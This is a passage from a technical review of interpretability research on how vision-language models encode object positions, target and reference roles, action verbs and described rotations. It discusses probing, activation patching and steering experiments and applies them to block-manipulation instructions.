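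Kang and colleagues found position information in a different part of the input, the words that name the objects. They asked questions that name two objects, such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a cat, and swapped the model's activations between each photograph and its mirror image. Swapping activations at the image tokens changed the answer only in early layers, while swapping them at the text tokens changed it only in later layers. Swapping them at just the two name tokens changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. This suggests that each object's position passes from the image tokens to its name, and from there to the rest of the text.

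To isolate the position, Kang and colleagues placed rendered objects in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid and recorded the activation at the object's name token. For object *o* in cell (*i*, *j*), they calculated

Δ(*o*; *i*, *j*) = **h**(*o*; *i*, *j*) − average of **h**(*o*) over all 16 cells

The subtraction removes whatever doesn't depend on the object's position, such as the fact that it is a dog. Averaging the result over many objects gives the "spatial ID" of the cell. The same method would work for blocks. One could render the block with the UPS logo in each of 16 places on the table, subtract the average, and repeat with other logos.

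Kang and colleagues did this for 11 models, using up to 86,400 pictures. The IDs form an approximate grid when plotted along a horizontal and a vertical direction. In some models these two directions are strongly correlated, so a probe for left and right might partly respond to height.

They then steered the models on photographs by adding one cell's ID to a name token and subtracting the opposite cell's ID. In the median model, this reversed which of "left" and "right" was more probable for about 64% of the questions, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The random vectors probably had such a large effect because the researchers scaled each ID to five times the length of the activation it was added to. The result shows that the models respond to these directions, but it doesn't show that differences of normal size have the same effect.

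Other results make it more likely that the IDs encode position. IDs from cells further to the right made "right" more probable. When the question was whether an object stood between two others, moving its ID between them made "yes" more probable. Moving an object's ID away from another object made "far" more probable. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, horizontal steering did not change answers about above and below, but vertical steering also affected answers about front and behind, so this model could confuse a raised block with a distant one in a block scene.

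The IDs are concentrated at the object names but also appear elsewhere. In a 7B Qwen model, adding IDs at the object names reversed 72% of answers, and adding them at the words "left" and "right" in the question reversed 48%.

The IDs also help locate errors. When LLaVA-1.5-7B or the 11B Llama 3.2 vision model answered wrongly, the positions encoded at the name tokens tended to be wrong too. In the failures that Ma and colleagues selected, by contrast, a probe could recover the correct relation. Inserting the correct IDs raised LLaVA's accuracy on rendered scenes by 13.4% but Llama's by only about 1%.

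### Why such a code should be nearly linear

Kang and colleagues give a short derivation that explains why a weighted sum can read these positions. Suppose that the image token at place *p* is

**x**_p = **s** + *P***ψ**(*p*) + a small error

where **s** describes what is there, **ψ**(*p*) is the list of numbers with which the model encodes the place, and *P* is a fixed matrix. Suppose also that the name token "UPS" draws its visual information almost entirely from the place *p** where the UPS block stands. An attention head then adds

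*W*(**s** + *P***ψ**(*p**))

to the activation of the name token, where *W* is another fixed matrix. Now move the block through all the places and subtract the average. The token's earlier content and *W***s** are the same every time, so they cancel, and what remains is

Δ(*p**) ≈ *WP*(**ψ**(*p**) − average of **ψ**)

The spatial ID doesn't depend on the object. For the UPS and Nvidia blocks, the IDs differ by *WP*(**ψ**(*p*_UPS) − **ψ**(*p*_Nvidia)), so one direction can distinguish left from right for every pair of logos.

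The derivation makes the ID linear in **ψ**, but not necessarily in the position itself. Many models encode position with sines and cosines, which are close to straight lines only over a small part of each wave, so only the slowest waves change almost evenly across a picture. Kang and colleagues checked the link for three models. A linear map from three dimensions of the position encoding accounted for 85 to 90% of the variation in the IDs, compared with 46 to 61% from two dimensions. They think the third dimension may be the distance from the centre, in which case the code isn't a perfectly flat map of the picture.

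The assumptions hold less well for blocks on a table than for flat shapes. A block looks larger closer to the camera and shows different sides in different places, so **s** changes with position and doesn't cancel completely. Averaging over logos wouldn't remove the remainder, because it affects all blocks in the same way. A probe could therefore partly rely on a block's apparent size. Rendering blocks of several sizes at each position would show whether it does.

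### How the two accounts fit together

The two accounts seem to disagree. Cui and colleagues found that the image tokens influence the answer almost to the end, and that the language model plays a secondary role. Kang and colleagues found that the image tokens lose their influence in the middle layers, after position information has reached the object names.

Much of the disagreement comes from the different questions the studies asked. Cui and colleagues asked for the colour of a square that the question doesn't name. There is therefore no name token for information about the square's position to move to, and the model has to get the colour from the picture. Kang and colleagues named both objects and asked only for the relation.

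Salazar and colleagues provide direct evidence that the route depends on the task. In Qwen3-VL-4B, they replaced the text tokens at every layer with those from a run on a different picture, so that text and image tokens supported different answers. When asked about relations between two objects, the model gave the answer supported by the text tokens in 98% of cases with simple shapes and 91% with photographs. When asked to name an object, it gave the answer supported by the image tokens in 100% of cases with simple shapes and 97% with photographs. When asked where a single object was, its answers matched the image tokens in all cases with simple shapes, but the text tokens in 90% of cases with photographs. A result on rendered blocks may therefore not hold for photographs of blocks, even when the question is the same.

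Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, tested the connection between the image tokens and the name tokens. When they replaced a picture's image tokens with those from a picture in which the two objects had swapped places, the positions encoded at the name tokens shifted towards the swapped arrangement in all three models. The answer flipped in 51 to 69% of cases, averaged over the layers at which they made the replacement. Swapping the two objects' location codes directly at the name tokens flipped up to 75%, 94% and 88% of answers in the three models at the best layers. These results support a chain from image tokens to name tokens to answer. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026), which edits the position code inside the vision encoder, suggests that the chain extends back to that code but doesn't test the whole chain.

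The strips have less effect in these models. Replacing only the objects and their strips flipped 34% of answers in LLaVA-1.6, 12% in InternVL3.5 and 5% in Pixtral, far fewer than replacing all the image tokens did. Patching the strips had more effect than patching the objects' own tokens, which agrees with Cui and colleagues, but a large share of the usable information must be elsewhere in the picture.

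Stöhr and colleagues found that patching any single head in the vision encoder had almost no effect. The encoder can still be important, because information spread over many heads would survive the replacement of one.

The studies also differ on how strongly the name tokens affect the answer. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, steered ten models with similar directions and asked which quarter of the picture an object was in. At the best layer, their directions produced the intended answer more often than random ones did, by less than 10 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and by up to 32.5 in Janus-Pro-7B. The effect was close to zero at the earliest layers, although Wang and Xu think the object's position can already be read there. Their test was harder than Kang and colleagues', since the answer had to change to one particular option out of four. They also steered less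 strongly, multiplying differences between average activations by five, while Kang and colleagues used vectors five times as long as the activation itself.

The effect of steering also depended on the prompt's wording. It nearly vanished in eight of the ten models when the prompt included "Let's think step by step", but remained in all ten when the prompt asked the model to describe where it saw the object. This is partly because Wang and Xu read the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after the prompt, when a model told to reason first would not yet give a letter. When they repeated the test in three models just before the actual answer, steering again raised the score of the intended letter.

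Steering can also change a model's answer probabilities without changing its written answer. In Janus, it changed the letter probabilities most with the describing prompt, but the accuracy of the full answers with that prompt didn't change. Experiments that steer a model on block scenes should therefore score its finished answers as well as the probabilities.

### The same relations without a picture

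If language models already have directions for "left" and "above" before they learn to process images, training on images may only need to connect image tokens to those directions. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in a text-only Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. Their sentences, such as "The cup is above the table", covered 61 objects and six relations.

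Linear probes at the end of the sentence identified the relation almost perfectly, but this alone is weak evidence that the model represents space, because the sentence contains the relation word. The arrangement of the relation vectors is more informative. Tehenan and colleagues report that the vectors for opposite relations point in roughly opposite directions, and that adding the vectors for "above" and "right" gives approximately the vector for "diagonally above and to the right". Both patterns are clear only after reducing the activations to a few dimensions. For the four diagonal relations, the average angle between the sum and the actual vector was 67 degrees in the full activations and 6 degrees after the reduction.

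They also steered the model at the last token before its answer and asked where an object was. In 100 trials per direction, the answer matched the intended direction every time for above, below and left, 79 times for right, 62 times for in front and 5 times for behind. Steering so close to the output may make the intended word more likely without changing any representation of the scene. The low success rate for "behind" is a concern for block scenes, where depth matters as much as left and right.

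Song and colleagues have stronger evidence, because their text describes a whole scene and the model has to work out the relation. They gave each description both to vision-language models and to the text-only language models they were built on. In both, the name tokens in the question encoded the objects' described locations, not the order in which the description mentioned them. Swapping the two location codes flipped up to 47%, 65% and 46% of answers in the three text-only models. The effect was smaller than with pictures, but it appeared at similar layers.

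Before rendering any images, a researcher can describe block scenes in words and test whether the language model can compare two positions. If it can't, the images aren't the main obstacle.

### Which block is to the left of which

To answer a question about left and right, a model that knows where two blocks are must still determine which one is the target, whose position the question asks about, and which is the reference. Song and colleagues call this role binding. The roles matter because "Is UPS to the left of Nvidia?" and "Is Nvidia to the left of UPS?" have opposite answers for the same picture.

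The test uses pairs of questions in which the objects change places in the picture or change roles in the question. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. With photographs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.9% of single questions correctly, 78.3% of the pairs with exchanged places and 81.0% of those with exchanged roles. Independent errors would produce a similar drop, since a model with that single-question accuracy would then get both answers right in about 79% of pairs. The pairs are more useful for detecting models that give nearly the same answer every time. Two text-only models scored 50% on single questions by nearly always choosing "left" or "above", and 0% on both kinds of pairs.

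To find the role in the activations, Song and colleagues compared the name token of the same object when it was the target and when it was the reference:

**d** = average of (**h**_target − **h**_reference)

In "Is UPS to the left or right of Nvidia?", the target (UPS) comes before the reference (Nvidia), so a difference calculated from such questions alone could simply encode the order of the names. The researchers therefore also included questions with the order reversed, such as "Relative to Nvidia, is UPS on the left or right?", and averaged over both wordings. The resulting direction was similar for different objects. Subtracting it from the target and adding it to the reference weakened the model's preference for the correct answer more than random changes of the same size did, mainly at early and middle layers.

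Strengthening the roles instead improved the answers. Song and colleagues estimated the direction on drawings of simple shapes and applied it unchanged to photographs. The share of role-reversed pairs with both answers correct rose from 70.6% to 73.9% in LLaVA-1.6, from 69.1% to 72.3% in Pixtral and from 96.1% to 96.6% in InternVL3.5. The gains were larger when the models received the scene as text, up to 8.8 points in Pixtral's text-only language model. Roles therefore influence the answers, but weak role binding seems to account for only a small part of the errors on pictures.

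Roles, like handedness, limit what a linear probe can find. Suppose the activation at the UPS name token were the sum of one vector for the side UPS is on and another for its role. The correct answer is "left" if UPS is the target and on the left, or if it is the reference and on the right. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations of side and role correctly, so its accuracy can't exceed 75% when the four combinations are equally common.

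Subtracting the reference's activation from the target's avoids this limit, but it requires the researcher to supply the roles, so the probe's success can't show that the model has assigned them. In "mirror Nvidia with UPS", the roles determine which block moves. To test whether the model has worked out the roles, researchers need instructions in which each block is sometimes the target and sometimes the reference, with the names in either order, and a probe whose input doesn't identify which block has which role.

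## Reading the verb: the word, the depicted action and the expected result

In "twist the red block", the verb determines how the named block moves. The claim that a model knows the verb can mean that it distinguishes "twist" from other words, that it recognises a twist in pictures, or that it represents the scene a twist would produce. Each claim needs its own probe and labels.

| Claim | What the model receives | Where the probe reads | Label |
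|---|---|---|---|
| It distinguishes the word | The instruction | The tokens after the verb, such as "red block" | Which verb the instruction contains |
| It recognises the action | Pictures from before and after a move, with no verb in the text | The block's image tokens in the second picture, or the answer token | How the block moved |
| It represents the result | One picture and the instruction | The tokens after the instruction | The block's heading after the twist |

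The word is the easiest to find, because the verb's token starts out as that word's vector. A stricter test is to train the probe on "twist the red block" and "push the red block", then run it on "spin the red block" and "slide the red block". If the probe classifies "spin" with "twist", the activations group these words by meaning. But a language model could have learned that grouping from text alone, so this result doesn't show that the vision-language model connects the verb with anything visible.

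For recognition, the label comes from the block's coordinates in the two scenes, and the text must not reveal what happened.

Suppose the red block has an arrow on top pointing away from the camera, and the instruction is to twist the block a quarter turn clockwise. The label for the expected result is then "right". The arrow's starting direction has to vary between scenes, because otherwise the instruction alone would predict the label.

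### Matching sentences with pictures

Most of the published evidence concerns recognition. The original studies of two well-known datasets, SVO-Probes and CV-Probes, scored models' outputs or measured how much single words contributed to those outputs. Despite the datasets' names, neither study trained classifiers on activations.

Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, introduced SVO-Probes, which covers 421 verbs in more than 48,000 sentence-picture pairs. They started from subject-verb-object triplets, such as "girl, lie, grass", found pictures for them through a web search and paid people to write the sentences. They then paired each sentence with a picture for a triplet that differs in one word, such as "girl, sit, grass". A model had to decide whether the sentence and picture matched.

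Hendricks and Nematzadeh's main model was right 60.8% of the time when the verb differed, compared with 67.0% for subjects and 73.4% for objects, where guessing would score 50%. The verb score is an average: the model accepted 93.8% of the matching pictures but rejected only 27.8% of those with the wrong verb. The same design, trained on a smaller, cleaner set of captions, rejected 55.5% of the wrong-verb pictures but accepted fewer matching ones, so part of the failure was a tendency to answer "match". A probe on the activations might have separated the pictures better than the model's answers did.

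In *Beyond Image-Text Matching*, Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024) tested four models of the same generation by hiding the verb in the correct sentence and checking whether it was among a model's five best guesses. It was in about 74% of cases, and they concluded that these models understand verbs better than the matching test suggests. But the figure was still 60 to 63% with the entire picture hidden, so the picture added only 11 to 15 percentage points. The models guessed most of the verbs from the other words and from what they had learned about captions.

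Beňová and colleagues also report that the models scored about 46% on the matching test, which is below chance. That figure depends on their averaging method, which counted every pair equally when about two thirds of the pairs were mismatches. If matches and mismatches are given equal weight, as in the original study, their ViLBERT model scores 58%, and 51.5% when the picture is hidden.

The tendency to say yes persisted in later models. In *Verb Mirage*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as "Is someone washing a cup?" about pictures of someone doing something else with a cup. Qwen2-VL-7B said yes to 93.8% of the actions that were in the picture, but its other scores imply it also said yes to about a third of those that weren't. The models also tended to accept common verbs that didn't apply and to reject rare ones that did. This is a concern for "twist" and "mirror",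 which are much rarer in captions than "hold" or "carry".

*CV-Probes* (Benova, Gregor and Gatt, 2024) tests a different kind of verb knowledge, using 27 verbs that depend on social knowledge, such as "beg". A woman sitting in the street with a cup in her hand may be begging or having a coffee. For each picture of such an action, the researchers found similar pictures that fit the plain description but not the verb.

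| Shortened captions with a social verb | Accepted when correct | Rejected when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 96.6% | 12.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 47.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| People | 98.3% | 79.5% |

BLIP-2 rejects wrong captions more often than people do, but it also rejects more than half of the correct ones. GPT-4o comes close to people on both kinds of caption.

Benova and colleagues then estimated how much the verb contributed to each answer using Shapley values, which compare a model's output with and without a word over many combinations of the other words and image patches. In the BLIP model, the verb pushed the output towards "match" by 0.30 on average when the model wrongly accepted a social verb, and by −0.03 when it correctly rejected one. They conclude that the verb doesn't influence the correct answers. But if the sign is ignored, the verb accounted for 36% of the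 text's contribution to those correct rejections. It probably pushed some answers towards "match" and others away from it, so the average was near zero. The analysis covers only 50 samples, so neither interpretation is certain.

Newer models name actions much better, but they can do this without following the action closely. In *Action Without Interaction* (2025), most models had the correct description of a video among their five best guesses more than 85% of the time. The models also had to draw a box marking where the hand touches or releases the object. On a scale where 1 is a perfect overlap with the correct box, Gemini 3 Pro averaged only 0.147 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.086.

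*EgoActionBench* (2026) tests detailed descriptions of actions in first-person videos. GPT-6 Astra scored 11 to 30 points below human experts on every measure, and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored another 23 to 40 points lower. So researchers who probe an open model of this size are studying one that recognises actions far less well than the best closed models.

### Probing a model that controls a robot

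Some models take a picture and an instruction and output robot movements instead of text. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on one of them, the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA. They recorded its activations during five successful episodes of each of ten simulated tasks.

OpenVLA's language model has 33 layers, counting the input embeddings. For each layer, Lu and colleagues trained one probe to predict 224 facts about objects, such as whether a bowl is on the plate, and another to predict 12 facts about the action, such as whether the gripper holds the bowl or should move towards the plate. They put all frames of an episode in either the training set or the test set, and dropped facts that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames.

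Accuracy was above 90% in most layers and clearly lower only at the input embeddings. Lu and colleagues had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such pattern. They attribute this to the lack of variety in the tasks. Only the two black bowls changed starting position, and the robot always had to put one of them on the plate.

The scores also lack a baseline. Lu and colleagues didn't balance the labels, so an accuracy above 90% means little for a fact that is true in only 5% of the frames.

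The experiment can't show anything about verbs, because every instruction was to pick up a bowl and place it on the plate. The action probes track the robot's progress through that one task. To test "twist", a researcher could use the same starting scenes for "twist the red block" and "push the red block", and read the activations before the arm moves. Any difference in the activations would then come from the instruction, because the pictures are identical until later frames show the movement.

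### How much of a verb is visible in the result

Recognition probes usually use pictures from before and after an action, which leave out the movement in between. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about the verb this loses. They used 27,271 episodes in which people steered a real robot arm and described the task in their own words. Seventeen verbs appear often enough in the descriptions to study.

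Li and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the verb from the arm's movements, from the first and last frames of the video, or from both. They used five-fold cross-validation, with the same folds and network design for each input. They used the networks' loss on unseen episodes to calculate the mutual information between each input and the verb, which is how many bits of uncertainty about the verb the input removes. The second column gives the total uncertainty about the verb without any input, in bits.

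| Verb | Possible | Movement | First and last frames | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 verbs | 2.717 | 1.260 | 1.483 | 1.542 |
| move (9,097 episodes) | 0.528 | 0.157 | 0.189 | 0.213 |
| fold (1,720) | 0.252 | 0.143 | 0.189 | 0.187 |
| turn (192) | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| push (119) | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.014 |

The movement adds only 0.059 bits to what the frames provide, while the frames add 0.282 bits to what the movement provides. Most of the information is in both inputs. A second, regression-based analysis gave the same pattern. For "turn", the verb closest to "twist", either input alone removes nearly all the uncertainty. "Push" is much harder to predict, and the frames alone provide little more than half the information that both inputs provide together, though this is based on 119 episodes.

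Even with both inputs, 1.175 bits of uncertainty remain. Some of this probably reflects word choice, because "move", "put" and "place" can all describe the same episode. The nine writers in the 2018 block corpus likewise described one placement in different ways.

The result for "turn" may be less impressive than it looks, because the frames show which object the robot handled and a classifier can use the object to predict the verb, such as "fold" for a cloth. The study doesn't include a comparison with the first frame alone, which would have shown how well the objects predict the verb. The cross-validation folds are balanced by verb but not grouped by object, so the same objects can occur in both training and test episodes.

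Li and colleagues also trained a compressed code for the arm's movements so that a language model could recover the instruction from it. One element of the code came from "turn" episodes 74% of the time. It also occurred with the instruction "lever vertical to front", which describes turning a lever without using the verb. They take this as a sign that the code reflects meaning rather than wording, but it may simply reflect the movement that a lever requires. Episodes in which the robot turns other things, such as blocks, could distinguish between the two explanations.

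These networks worked from robot recordings and the features of a separate vision model, so the figures show what a model could learn from such data, but not what any vision-language model represents.

Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, tested whether an action's results help a model learn verbs. They trained small models on examples that each had a picture from before an action, a description of the action and a picture from after it. Some models only learned to describe the action from the two pictures. Others spent half of their training predicting one picture from the description and the other picture.

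Predicting pictures helped models learn verbs. For verb-object combinations that didn't occur in training, the typical probability a model gave the correct verb rose from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 265, which is still very low. Models also needed 19 to 29% fewer training steps to reach a given level of learning on verbs defined by their result, such as "slice", but learned verbs defined by the manner of movement, such as "pet", almost no faster. By the end of training, however, the best mixture had improved both kinds of verb by similar amounts, so the evidence that visible results matter more for result verbs comes only from learning speed.

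### How the instruction changes the image tokens

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) found in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* that when the instruction comes before the picture, its wording changes how image tokens represent objects. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B a question such as "How many shapes are red in the image?", followed by a picture of three coloured shapes. They then used a linear probe to predict, from each shape's image tokens, whether the question was about that shape.

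In Qwen2.5-VL, the probe's accuracy was close to chance (50%) in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. When Song and colleagues replaced the question with an empty text, a description of all three shapes or a description of shapes that weren't in the picture, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. Mentioning a shape is therefore not enough to produce the effect.

They also showed that the model uses this mark. They averaged the difference between a shape's tokens when the question was about it and when it wasn't, and added the resulting vector to other shapes. For example, when the picture contained one green shape and the question was how many green shapes there were, adding the vector to a blue cross could change the answer from 1 to 2. This worked in about 60% of the counting cases and in nearly all cases for yes-or-no and spatial questions, more often than random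 vectors of the same length did. Vectors from the drawings also worked on photographs.

The wording also affected how the model encoded the shapes' properties. The instruction "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" strengthened the part of the activations that encodes shape, and replacing "shape" with "color" strengthened the part that encodes colour. In a spatial task, the colour and shape of the object in question became more prominent in the late layers. When Song and colleagues froze that object's tokens so that later layers couldn't change them, the model preferred the correct answer less strongly.

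None of these experiments involved verbs, but they affect how a researcher should read a verb from image tokens. "Twist the red block" may mark the red block as the relevant one, and "push the red block" would do the same. A probe that detects this mark identifies the target of the instruction but not its verb. "Twist" might also strengthen the representation of the block's heading, and "push" that of its position, but nobody appears to have tested this.

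A probe could also succeed because the word "twist" has left a trace in every image token, whichever block it applies to. Instructions with two blocks can rule this out:

- "Twist the red block and push the blue block."
- "Push the red block and twist the blue block."

Both sentences contain the same words and make both blocks relevant. A probe on the red block's image tokens can tell them apart only if these tokens reflect which verb applies to the red block. The researcher should also include both sentences with their halves in reverse order, so that neither the first verb nor the first colour predicts the answer.

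### Crossing verbs with blocks and end states

Suppose 90% of "twist" scenes involve the red block and 90% of "push" scenes involve the blue block. If the two verbs are equally common, a probe that detects only colour will score 90%, including on new scenes that follow the same pattern. The end state can also reveal the verb. If twisted blocks always end up at an angle and pushed blocks always stay square to the table, a probe can identify the verb from the block's final orientation alone.

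Models trained to recognise actions do rely on such patterns. In *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (2026), a model had to name combinations of verb and object that were missing from its training videos. It mislabelled 44.7% of the videos of "unfolding paper", answering "folding paper" in 80 of the 140 errors. Paper had been the most common object of "folding" in training.

Ma and colleagues' study of before-and-after pictures provides another example. With one of their training mixtures, the typical probability of the correct noun fell from about 1 in 3 for familiar verb-noun combinations to 1 in 28 for new ones, although the pictures showed the object in both cases. A drop this large suggests that the model had also learned which objects usually go with which verbs, though some of the new combinations may contain harder nouns.

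To fix this, each verb should occur equally often with each block, starting position and final heading. Some twists then have to turn a tilted block until it is square to the table, and some pushes have to move a block that is already tilted. Colour and final heading then no longer predict the verb. The 2018 instructions can't provide this balance because people chose their verbs to suit each step, so the scenes have to be generated.

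Holding out some verb-block combinations makes the test stricter. With four verbs and four blocks, a researcher could leave one block per verb out of the training set, a different block each time, and test only on these four combinations. The probe still sees every verb with three blocks and every block with three verbs. But if "twist" never occurs with the red block in training, a probe that relies on colour will predict one of the other three verbs for it, so it will be wrong on every test scene. A score well above 25% therefore can't come from colour. A low score is less informative, since the probe may have learned from the missing combination that red blocks don't twist.

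Ma and colleagues also tested whether a model takes the result into account. They kept the picture from before the action, replaced the picture from after it with the result of another action, and measured how much the probability of the correct verb fell. For comparison, they trained other models on the same pictures, but in tasks that involved predicting a picture, they swapped the descriptions among actions that started from the same picture. The replacement affected these models less in every comparison, so seeing more pictures can't explain the whole effect. In a version of the test with blocks, the replacement could show the red block pushed instead of twisted, and a probe that recognises the action should then change its prediction from "twist" to "push".

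## Testing twist: whether a described rotation changes what the model represents

The arrow on the red block points away from the camera, and the text describes a quarter turn clockwise. No picture shows the result, so the model has to work out that the arrow will point right. *SpatialProbe* states what this requires of the model's activations:

*T*(*E*(*x*), *g*) ≈ *E*(*x*_g)

Here *x* is the original picture, *g* is the operation and *x*_g is a picture of the scene after the operation. *E* is the representation that the model forms from a picture, and *T* is the change that a description of *g* makes to it. Applying *T* to the representation of *x* should give the representation of *x*_g, a property called equivariance. For the red block, when the model receives the original picture and the words "a quarter turn clockwise", its activations should resemble those for a picture in which the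 arrow already points right.

The two sets of activations can't match exactly, because only one of the inputs contains a description of a twist. *SpatialProbe* therefore compares them only on the property in the question. If a probe predicts "right" from the activations for the turned block, it should also predict "right" from the activations for the original block with a description of the twist.

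### Why a twist may be harder than a push

If activations encode a block's position as coordinates, the model could carry out "push the block 20 cm to the right" by adding the same vector to the activation wherever the block stands.

No fixed vector can do this for a twist. Suppose the activations encode the arrow's direction as a point on a circle. A clockwise quarter turn then requires these changes:

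| Start | End | Vector to add |
|---|---|---|
| away (0, 1) | right (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| right (1, 0) | towards (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| towards (0, −1) | left (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| left (−1, 0) | away (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The four vectors all differ and add up to zero, so adding one fixed vector for the word "twist" is not enough. The model has to combine the angle of the twist with the starting direction. Real models may not use such a simple code, but this is a reason to expect "push" to work better than "twist".

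### A probe that has never seen the effect of a twist

*SpatialProbe* tested described movements and rotations on the same 18 open models and tabletop scenes that it used to compare reading places. Each movement shifts an object by 10 to 40 cm in one of six directions. Each rotation turns an object about one of three axes, either by 30, 60 or 90 degrees in either direction or by 180 degrees.

The researchers trained the probe on questions in which the text describes an operation on an object other than the one in question. With blocks, the text might describe a twist of the blue block while the question is about the red one. The label is the red block's visible direction. The training text therefore includes descriptions of operations, but the probe gets no examples of what a twist does to the object in question. If it were trained on described twists, with the final direction as the label,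 it could learn for itself what a quarter turn does, and its success would be little evidence about the model.

They then tested the probe on descriptions that do involve that object. They included a scene only if a probe could read the direction correctly from both the original picture and a picture of the result. A failure therefore can't be because a probe is unable to read either direction when it is visible.

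Each scene has two descriptions. One describes an action that changes the red block's direction, such as a twist, and the other describes an action that doesn't, such as a push. The probe has to predict the new direction in the first case and the original one in the second. This rules out a probe that changes its prediction whenever something happens to the red block.

The words alone might still produce the right pattern. The control mentioned earlier, or bystander control, measures how often they do by applying the same operations to the blue block instead. The forward score is the difference:

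forward score = share of scenes with the pattern − share with the pattern in the control

For example, if the probe showed the pattern in 45 of 100 scenes with the red block and 10 of 100 with the blue block, the forward score would be 35 points.

### Movements update position, rotations update almost nothing

These are the average forward scores, in percentage points:

| Where the probe reads | Described movement | Described rotation |
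|---|---|---|
| The object's image tokens | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The object's name token | 12.2 | 0.6 |
| The answer token | 27.6 | 4.7 |

Describing a rotation hardly changes the direction the model encodes, whereas describing a movement changes the encoded position in a minority of scenes. The rotation score stayed near zero at the other layers too, and nonlinear probes gave the same result.

The image tokens didn't change in either case, although the researchers put the description before the picture so that it could affect the tokens. Song and colleagues found that a question placed before the picture can mark the relevant shapes in the image tokens. Marking an object there is evidently easier than moving or turning it.

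The score for twists alone could differ somewhat from the rotation score, because the rotation score combines all three axes and only rotations about the vertical axis are twists. The rotation score also includes questions about which of two cubes ends up above the other, and a twist can't change that.

The probe also detects the result of a described rotation only if the model represents it in the same way as a visible direction. A model could represent the expected direction differently, and the probe would miss it. In that case, though, we should expect the models to answer questions about the result correctly, and for quarter turns they mostly didn't.

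### Rotated means opposite

At the name token, the description of a rotation did shift the activations, and the direction of the shift was the same for different questions. Descriptions of movements that leave the answer unchanged shifted them in almost exactly the same direction (the cosine between the two was 0.998, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). *SpatialProbe* concludes that the description marks the object as operated on but not as rotated.

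A shared direction can't be the rotation itself, because a rotation requires a different change for each starting direction. For the same reason, the cosine doesn't rule out further changes that vary from question to question. The forward score is the evidence against such changes.

A wrong answer could mean that a model misread the starting direction or that it failed to apply the rotation. To separate the two, the researchers added a sentence that gave the starting direction, such as that the laptop's screen initially faces left. Accuracy rose by 50.7 points for 180-degree rotations, with every model improving, but fell by 3.3 points for 90-degree rotations. With this sentence added, 48.6% of the models' answers to the 90-degree questions named the direction opposite the starting one.

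The models seem to treat "rotated" as "now facing the other way", which is correct for a half-turn. A twist experiment with only half-turns would therefore overestimate what they can do. The same problem affects the four balanced scenes in which mirrorings alternate with half-turns, because a model could answer "opposite" for every half-turn and "unchanged" for every mirroring. Adding quarter-turns would expose this rule.

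### When the model sees both pictures

The models might have trouble with rotations only when they aren't shown the result. *SpatialProbe* tested this by giving 17 models pictures from before and after an operation and probing for which operation it was. The scores below are percentage points above the better of two probes that are each given only one of the pictures.

The direction of a movement was easy to read from the encoder output, scoring 43.3 points. For rotations, the axis scored at most 6.6 points in any of the four places, and the direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, at most 4.8. The size of the angle scored 23.6 points at the answer token. It averaged 11.1 at the name token, where rotations of 30 degrees scored 39.3 and larger ones at most 3.5. This suggests that small rotations are recognisable from the activations, but large ones are hardly distinguishable from each other.

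*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found a similar pattern in three models that compared two views of an object. The researchers probed the last token of the prompt at the final layer, where the model produces its answer. On an adjusted scale with a maximum of 100, the probes scored 100 for detecting that the object had rotated, 15.4 to 31.5 for the rough angle and 13.0 to 15.7 for the exact angle. The probes beat the models' own answers on the rough angle by 17.3 to 19.2 points, so the models also did not use some of the available information.

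Recognising a twist is much easier than measuring its angle. A probe that separates "twist" from "push" in before-and-after pictures may detect only that the block's orientation changed, so it also needs to be tested on how far the block turned.

### Editing the direction

To find out whether the answers depend on the encoded direction, *SpatialProbe* edits it:

**h**′ = **h** + α Π(**t** − **h**)

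Here **t** is the average activation for a chosen direction, say "right", and Π keeps only the part of the difference that distinguishes the possible answers. The edit moves that part towards "right" and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The score is how much more often the model answers "right" after this edit than after a random edit of the same size.

Without any described operation, editing the encoder output raised the chosen answer by 36.9 points for questions about which cube is above and by 14.8 points for the direction an object faces. The effect was under 2 points for the direction of a part, such as a handle. After a described operation, the effect was still 27.4 points for above and below, but only 4.9 for the direction an object faces, and it fell in all 18 models.

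This drop is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an edit changes the arrow from "away" to "right" and the text describes a clockwise quarter turn. A model that applied the turn correctly would answer "towards", but the score counts only "right". A model could therefore score low because it ignores the edited direction or because it uses that direction and applies the turn correctly. The wrong answers to quarter-turn questions suggest that these models mostly don't apply the turn, but the edit doesn't prove it. In a test with blocks, a researcher could also count how often the answer matches the edited direction after the twist.

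Removing the encoded direction or position by replacing it with the average over all possible answers had little effect. It lowered accuracy by at most 6.4 points more than a random edit did, and only when the question described no operation. The models may also store the information elsewhere. Edits at the answer token raised the chosen answer by 12 to 50 points in every condition, so the final step from activation to answer works, and whatever goes wrong with rotations happens earlier.

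### Whether two shapes fit

The questions about whether two cube shapes fit together are close to what a builder has to judge before twisting a block into place. The probes scored low on these questions, and the little that the probe on the image tokens could detect was mostly whether a shape was turned. It correctly classified 70.8% of cases where two shapes didn't fit because one needed turning, but only 45.3% of cases where they didn't fit because of their shapes. The models' own answers were no better than chance.

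### Planning with a robot arm

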